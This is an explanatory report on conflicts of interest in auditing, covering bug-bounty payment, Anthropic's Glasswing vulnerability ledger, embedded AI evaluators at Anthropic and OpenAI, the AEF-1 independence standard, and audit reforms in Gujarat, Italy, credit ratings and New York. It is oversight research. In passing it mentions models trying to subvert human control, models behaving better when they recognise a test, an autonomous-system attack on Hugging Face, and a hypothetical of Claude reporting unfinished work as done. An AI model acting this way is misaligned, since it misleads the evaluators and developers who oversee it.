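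Testers could also gain by exaggerating how long a task took. If METR relied on the tester's time, reporting ten hours instead of eight would raise the bounty by $600. An inflated time would also make an AI system that completed the task look more capable. METR asked testers to record their progress regularly and, on programming tasks, to save successive versions of their code, which makes exaggeration harder. If METR had chosen the testers itself and paid them a flat fee, they would have had no stake in the result.

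UK AISI ran a similar program in 2024–25 but paid authors in stages. Authors whose designs passed a review by its technical staff received feedback as they built the task and £2,000 for computing costs. They received full payment only after the finished task met the institute's criteria. UK AISI expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, or £100 to £200 per hour of development.

METR based payment on how long a task takes to complete, which a second person can measure more easily than how long someone spent writing it. UK AISI based payment on both writing time and the quality of the task, so an author could not earn more just by working slowly. Unlike the prize filter for Humanity's Last Exam, neither program made payment depend on AI models failing the task, so a wrong answer key did not directly help an author get paid. Both organizations wanted working tasks for their own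 tests, so they had a reason not to reject good ones.

### A finder that keeps its own score

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to look for security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source programs to their maintainers, often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the results. It earns no bounty for these findings, but a high count is good publicity for its models.

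Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported to maintainers without the outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares the 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls this "a staggering failure." That would be a success rate of 0.6%, but maintainers had not yet heard about most of the findings, and many may not be real flaws. The 629 patches equal about 12% of the 5,087 reported findings.

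Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the count of 217 covers only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) do not explain why the two numbers are so far apart. The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes between September and November. Anthropic's total for patches rose by 208 in that time, from the 421 that VulnCheck's researcher Garrity (2026) reported in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* to 629 in November.

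VulnCheck's doubts about Anthropic's accuracy rate are better founded. The 94.2% rate is the share of the 6,376 reviewed findings that the security firms confirmed. They had reviewed only 17% of all the findings, and Anthropic gives priority to those that appear most serious, so the rest may be less reliable. The rate also counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic chose the six firms, so they were working for the company whose claims they checked.

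Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck. The service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request findings that no one at Anthropic has checked yet, so the maintainers take on some of the work of judging the claims.

Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic sent 45 reports to the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the 34 that VulnCheck tracked, the curl project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. It therefore rejected 76% of the 25 it had assessed. VulnCheck uses this result to question the 94.2% figure, but it also attributes the reports to OSS Scanner. If those reports did not go through the outside review, the 94.2% figure does not cover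 them.

Claude also seems to overrate the severity of its findings. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Maintainers may understate flaws in their own software, so Claude's errors may not explain the whole gap.

The critics have interests too. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Cornelißen runs a smaller AI project that looks for them. Poireault asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply by publication.

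In June, Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. The ledger partly addresses this complaint. As PeerBench's contributors do with their tests, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and usually releases the details once maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. The hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the date in the ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash.

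In November, Anthropic publicly lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than its accuracy rate, though a slower one. Maintainers decide what to patch, and they gain nothing from a higher score for Anthropic.

### Who settles a disputed claim

When a finder and an operator disagree, someone has to make the final decision. The table compares four possibilities.

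| Method | Final decision | Main conflict of interest | Main practical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator decides | Operator | Saves money by rejecting claims | The finder has nowhere else to go |
| Platform mediates | Usually the operator | Platform depends on operators' fees | The platform may only be able to recommend payment |
| Outside arbitrator | Arbitrator | May depend on whoever chooses the arbitrator | Cost, and access to confidential evidence |
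| Vote | Voters | May have money riding on the result | Voters may lack expertise or access to the evidence |

Security researchers have complained publicly about HackerOne's mediation. In late 2022, TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes* quoted Tommy DeVoss, who had earned more than $2 million on the platform and called its mediation "worthless." Another researcher, Patrick Martin, said BMW's program had quietly fixed a flaw but left the report unanswered and unpaid for ten months. Justin Kennedy said a dispute over about ten flaws was still unresolved more than a month after a request for mediation.

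HackerOne replied that it had sided with finders in 74% of valid mediation requests that year. HackerOne decides which requests are valid, so this figure doesn't contradict the complaints. It also doesn't measure how long finders waited.

How a platform charges its customers affects which side it has reason to favor. HackerOne used to take a 20% commission on bounties, so it earned more when customers paid more. Katie Moussouris, its former policy chief, called this a "perverse incentive." By 2022, HackerOne had moved most customers to subscriptions. Under a subscription, it no longer earns more from higher bounties, but it still has reason to avoid losing the customer. HackerOne also has a fund for finders whose reports it thinks a customer mishandled, which lets it compensate them without forcing the customer to pay. The fund had paid out $38,650 that year.

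HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* limits mediation to finders with a positive "signal," a score based on their past reports. The rule discourages frivolous appeals, but a newcomer whose valid reports were wrongly rejected could lose the right to contest them. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* also rules out mediation for reports that have been closed for more than three months.

Other platforms also leave important decisions to the operator. Intigriti can arrange compensation and may suspend a program that loses more than five mediation cases in a year, but the program's operator has the final say on severity, which often determines the reward. Immunefi's *Mediation* rules, which cover bounties for blockchain software, describe the platform's assessment as "a strong recommendation and not a final verdict."

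An outside arbitrator can do more if both sides agree in advance to accept the decision. The government experts in Gray Swan's 2025 contest came close to this role. Arbitration makes more sense for large claims, since a $2,000 review costs more than a $1,000 bounty but only 4% of a $50,000 one. The operator should not be able to choose the arbitrator alone, because an arbitrator who wants more work would then have a reason to favor the operator.

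Some prediction markets, where people bet on future events, settle disputed outcomes by a vote that bettors can join. Suppose a voter would collect $10,000 if the answer is "yes" and would lose a $500 deposit for voting with the minority. Whatever the truth is, voting "yes" is profitable on average if that vote has more than about a 5% chance of deciding the result. A larger deposit would reduce this temptation but, like PeerBench's reputation scores, would also discourage honest dissent.

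Voting is even less suitable for claims about AI safeguards, because the operator would have to show a dangerous method to many people. Other finders would also be poor voters if they shared a fixed prize pool, since each claim they rejected would increase their own payment.

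## Evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate

In a bounty program, the company judges claims against itself. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began letting outsiders do some of the judging from inside their offices. These embedded evaluators can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and question staff. But the company still chooses whom to admit, and it may also pay them, limit what they see or remove passages from their reports.

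The push followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access." Anthropic made a similar commitment.

### Accenture at Anthropic

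Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 18, 2026) describes the deal. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

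Anthropic pays its independent evaluator directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when the company announced the funding, it said the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither exists yet. Either would mean that Anthropic no longer paid its own evaluator.

The fee is only part of the conflict of interest, because Accenture also buys and sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to help large organizations adopt Anthropic's Claude models. They planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and to give tens of thousands of Accenture's developers the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the rollout to developers the company's largest deployment ever. The companies also began developing products together for banks,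 hospitals and government agencies.

Suppose Accenture's evaluators find that Claude sometimes reports finishing work it has not done. Publishing this could make a bank hesitate to buy a Claude-based service that other Accenture employees are trying to sell. Accenture would have this conflict of interest even if someone other than Anthropic paid for the evaluation.

Accenture is too large to depend on one contract. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, out of total revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the managers who run the evaluation, or the joint business group, may depend on Anthropic much more than the firm as a whole does.

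The announcement did not settle who could delay or redact Accenture's findings. Anthropic wrote that many details were still being worked out, and that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave similar access to METR, which raises donations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment Anthropic supplies.

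Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact any non-public information. METR published its first two reports under the new arrangement on November 5. It could disclose whether Anthropic had required redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that AI systems will speed up the development of still more powerful ones. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic could have left out the disagreement.

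The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can remove even when it has no veto. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of support is missing. They still can't check whether the evidence justifies the conclusions, and METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

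Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from two weeks earlier, had stricter terms. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. But the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the Risk Report, not the extensive company data that METR's team used in November. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence, because an evaluator with better access has more material that the company may want to remove.

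### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. The table draws on announcements by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Transluce, some of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before Apollo can publish it |
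| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

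The nonprofit research lab Transluce describes its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions.

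The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because an AI company may use a model for months before releasing it. As a partial remedy, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring complaints to it. The committee can act on unpublished findings, but the public has to trust it.

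Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee says that a safety monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency." Apollo's terms also prevent OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

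OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles gave AI developers time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a newly found way around a safeguard, but less sense for a judgment that OpenAI's tests are poorly designed, because nobody could use that judgment to carry out an attack.

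The critics NPR interviewed focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and it doesn't claim to have the access Altman promised.

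Mowshowitz thought that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI, which would make it a second-party evaluator.

### A standard for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR and Transluce, had already written a standard called AEF-1. The document is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results. Four of its provisions deal with conflicts of interest:

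- Section 2.2 concerns control. The developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.4 concerns disclosure. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
- Section 2.4(3) concerns equity, and covers any stake in the evaluator held by one of the developer's competitors. The evaluator has to disclose the stake but does not have to withdraw.
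- Section 2.4(5) concerns employment. It asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

Most of these provisions call for disclosure, and only the one on control is an outright ban. Accenture's business with Anthropic would not clearly violate that ban, since a supplier can have a valuable customer without controlling that customer.

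The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further. It rules out payment or any other reward that depends on the findings, as well as other significant business between the evaluator and frontier AI developers. The letter appeared on September 18, the same day as the Accenture deal, with more than 100 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares the deal with the letter's main conditions.

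| Condition in the letter | The Accenture deal |
|---|---|
| No AI developer owns or governs the evaluator | Met |
| No other significant business with AI developers | Not met. Accenture uses Claude widely and sells services built on it |
| No reward that depends on the findings | Depends on the contract. A flat fee would meet the condition, but Accenture's sales of Claude services could still suffer from a bad result |
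| Evaluator has full editorial control, and redactions are narrow and time-limited | Unsettled when Anthropic announced the deal |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Largely met, since Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Doubtful while Anthropic pays directly |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Partly promised, as access "comparable to an employee's" |

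The deal therefore does not meet a condition that the signatories consider a minimum. The two announcements came out on the same day, so it would be unfair to accuse Anthropic of ignoring the letter. But Anthropic had known about Accenture's other business for at least nine months.

Some signatories also stood to gain from a ban on evaluators doing other business with AI developers. People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, and the ban would exclude large consulting firms that might compete with their organizations for evaluation work. The reason for the ban is still sound, because those firms have a commercial interest regardless of who points it out.

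Transluce's pilot meets almost the opposite set of the letter's conditions. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, but it gives Transluce less access than an employee has and bans it from publishing results about internal models, a restriction that the letter's narrow list of reasons for redaction does not cover. An evaluator can therefore avoid payment, the conflict critics notice first, and still depend heavily on the company.

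### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent enough to set the rules. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, and how people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

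People involved in the Forum responded by referring Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published later, on December 3, argues that the standard misses five kinds of conflict. Bak-Coleman illustrates them with an invented evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes money from their father's charity, and receives a job offer from his sister while evaluating her company. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this, although the general duty to disclose conflicts might.

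#### Past and future jobs

AEF-1's employment question covers only evaluators who work for the developer at the same time. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer "no." By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* considers interests relevant if they date from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman's most striking example comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. He writes that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was literally correct. His source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist had no question about them. The example is therefore good evidence of a gap in AEF-1, but it gives little reason to think METR hid a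 conflict.

Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict in this case. Someone hoping for a job offer has a reason to be agreeable, and the redactions make it harder for readers to check their work. Under METR's policy on conflicts, the question is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Many readers probably would, unless the person had little influence on the conclusions. Moving the evaluator to another project until the talks ended would have been safer.

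Bak-Coleman gives two other examples. One researcher had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists them as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. The researcher later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. Past work for a company can bias an evaluator for or against it, through loyalty or resentment. Requiring evaluators to disclose recent jobs would burden them very little, because nobody would have to leave the project.

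OpenAI's rules for its pilot cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, so at least one company has gone beyond the AEF-1 question on this point.

#### Competitors' stakes

Section 2.2 prevents OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses OpenAI, but it does not expressly prevent control by Anthropic, a competitor that could benefit from a harsh report.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. OpenAI's announcement confirms that Goodfire is one of its assessors. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire's announcement of a $50 million funding round in April 2025 as evidence that Anthropic invested in the company. He acknowledges that the announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

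Goodfire may have a stronger reason to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may want to keep a future sale possible. This would bias its judgment in the opposite direction from Anthropic's investment, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

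The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. They treat a relationship with a drug's competitor as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluation team could similarly let a conflicted expert explain a technical point but not help decide the conclusion.

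#### Family, future access and donors

Family, friends and colleagues can also create conflicts of interest. An evaluator can give up every share and still want a sibling's company to do well. No checklist can cover every friendship in a field this small, but it could ask about siblings, parents and close collaborators.

The prospect of future access creates a conflict of interest that is harder to deal with, because it can arise without any payment or personal tie. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may not be invited back. The OpenAI pilot has this problem. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not finalized the details. Transluce therefore has to write its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give it next time. The letter's call for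 protection against retaliation addresses this concern, but it would be difficult to prove that a company had declined to renew an agreement because of an unflattering finding. Agreeing on the second assessment before the first report came out would reduce the pressure.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose money if the evaluator's warnings lowered the shares' value. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares to charities and that former employees have sold theirs. These steps reduce the financial gain, but he argues that the public would still have reason to doubt the evaluators' independence.

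Donors can also have a nonfinancial interest. Many of the charities he describes aim to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so an evaluator they fund might gain support by finding that the risks are high. Publishing each major donor's identity and AI investments would help readers notice possible conflicts of both kinds.

These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against a strong bias toward the company, though this is only one case. In a better test, evaluators with and without ties to a company would judge the same confidential evidence separately, then publish how often they disagreed.

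### Whether access is worth the conflict

Defenders of embedded evaluation can accept much of this criticism and still prefer a compromised insider to an outsider who sees very little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while the company uses it internally, and the danger may depend on how well the company monitors it. Some models may behave better when they recognize a test. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, but an outsider who sees only the finished model cannot check the company's internal monitoring.

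A simple calculation shows when access could be worth some loss of independence. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious problem. An independent evaluator with poor access finds 20% of the problems and reports every one it finds, while an embedded evaluator finds 80% but holds back a quarter of what it finds. Assume neither raises false alarms.

| | Independent, poor access | Embedded, some suppression |
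|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 6 | 24 |
| Problems reported | 6 | 18 |
| Models with a clean report | 94 | 82 |
| Share of clean reports that are wrong | 26% | 15% |

The embedded evaluator would report more problems than the independent evaluator unless it suppressed at least three-quarters of its findings. But readers can't trust an evaluator's report of no problems unless they know roughly how much it suppresses, and redactions make that hard to estimate. The independent evaluator's limits are easier to see because it can describe exactly what it could not test.

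The choice of evaluator also depends on who is available. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the companies consider few organizations qualified. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to test the company's methods for preventing models from scheming against their developers. This experience helps Apollo find weaknesses, but it may also be reluctant to criticize methods it helped test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would also make it easier to replace an evaluator that had become too close to a company.

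The most difficult constraint is that evaluators need the company's consent. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's pilot partly because the company was acting voluntarily. If evaluators insist on perfect terms, a company can choose someone less demanding, or nobody. This gives evaluators a reason to cooperate. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all refused to work without the right to publish results on internal models, OpenAI could not get one of them to give up that right by threatening to choose another. The Forum's letter is a step toward such common terms, though signatories don't have to refuse work that falls short of them.

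### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to give readers a short way to tell a six-week review of selected tests from a long investigation of an entire company. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

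They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them, according to a summary by RockCyber. They judged the top two levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible. RockCyber's summary describes access to non-public information as the main difference between strong and weak evidence. By that measure, METR's November assessment of Anthropic is much stronger than a test of a released model, even though readers can't see most of the evidence.

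Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is closest to AAL-1, because it lasts six weeks and covers an agreed set of tests. Accenture could reach a higher level if Anthropic gives it the promised access, but Accenture also has the larger commercial conflict. A company that advertises its assurance level should therefore publish its evaluator's fees and other business ties alongside that level.

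## Ways of choosing and paying auditors

An AI company usually picks its own outside evaluator, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay Accenture. Many factories, bond issuers and employers also choose and pay the people who check them, and researchers have measured how this affects the results. Some of the best evidence on whether a different arrangement would help comes from India and Italy, where governments took the choice away from the organization being audited.

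### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help.

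The original rules already contained safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

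The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- **Assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- **Rechecks.** Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings without notice, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that this could happen.
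- **Bonus.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants audited under the old rules, which showed how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from a plant's boiler, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

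Across all pollutants, auditors working under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, while rechecks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

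About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the experimenters belong, reports this as a 28% reduction in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

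The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, and they had the most to lose from an honest audit. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or disconnected the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

#### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show the effect of each change, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. There were too few plants to test them separately, and the changes probably depend on one another. For example, a plant can bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecks the readings, and an auditor who faces rechecks may still want a reputation for leniency if the plant does the hiring.

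Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of the second. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so another change at that time could have contributed.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for the package as a whole but weak evidence for any one part of it, such as central payment. It also shows that two common safeguards, the time limit and the threat of losing a certificate, are not enough, because both were already in force when auditors were filing false reports.

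In 2015 Gujarat adopted much of the package. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL.

### Italian mayors lose their choice of auditor

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor, because it left the rules on pay unchanged. Municipalities in Italy need professional auditors to review their budgets, and the mayor's majority on the council used to appoint them. From December 2012, local offices of the Interior Ministry drew the auditors at random from a list as each term expired.

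Auditors' terms ended at different times for historical reasons, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare municipalities that switched early with those that switched later, across 5,603 municipalities in total. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 57% got a second term. Afterward, both figures were about 1% or less.

Municipalities with randomly drawn auditors repaid 9% more debt and improved their net budget surplus by 8%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax. The effects were larger where the previous auditor was more likely to have been too close to the mayor.

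This is indirect evidence about honesty, because Vannutelli measured the health of the budgets, not the accuracy of the audits. Besides randomizing the choice of auditor, the reform ended reappointment and drew in almost 14,000 new auditors, and both changes seem to have contributed to the benefits. Vannutelli also notes that the benefits grew with the auditor's expertise, so a random draw may help less when it selects someone less qualified.

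The reform was also hard to keep. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

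When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also started charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

A company that hires a credit rating agency may share favorable private information with it, so a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating to test whether agencies protect their clients.

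Disney took out one of these loans in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. Agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a client in a given quarter when the cost to the client was one standard deviation higher, although the loan's terms would not affect their decisions if they considered only credit risk. The effect was larger for potentially more profitable clients. Among companies with the same rating, those facing more costly downgrades were also closer to default by a standard financial measure, which is hard to explain by agencies having favorable private information about them.

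#### What reforms changed

US authorities have tried to improve ratings without changing who picks the agency. In a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the agencies began to require payment upfront, which makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee until it gets the rating it wants. S&P and Moody's later reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and promised again to keep business concerns out of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies' reluctance to downgrade remained largely stable from 2001 to 2016, with no sign that the settlements weakened it.

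More competition may make matters worse, because an unhappy client has more firms to switch to. Herpfer and Maturana cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

Expert readers partly corrected for the conflict of interest. Banks charged higher interest on loans where a downgrade would cost the borrower more, then sold those loans sooner and more often than other loans. The funds that bought them corrected for it much less. If AI evaluations work the same way, large customers with their own specialists may learn to discount a generous evaluation, while smaller ones may take it at face value.

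Having investors pay for credit ratings again would change the direction of the bias without eliminating it. An investor who already owns a bond wants a high rating too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which a client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

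### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an employer that uses software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to obtain a bias audit every year and post a summary. The employer or the software's vendor can choose and pay the auditor, so the usual arrangement applies to these AI audits too.

The audit mainly compares the rates at which the software advances different groups of applicants. If it advances 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

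The city's rules define an independent auditor as one capable of objective and impartial judgment. They exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the software, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. They do not exclude an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year.

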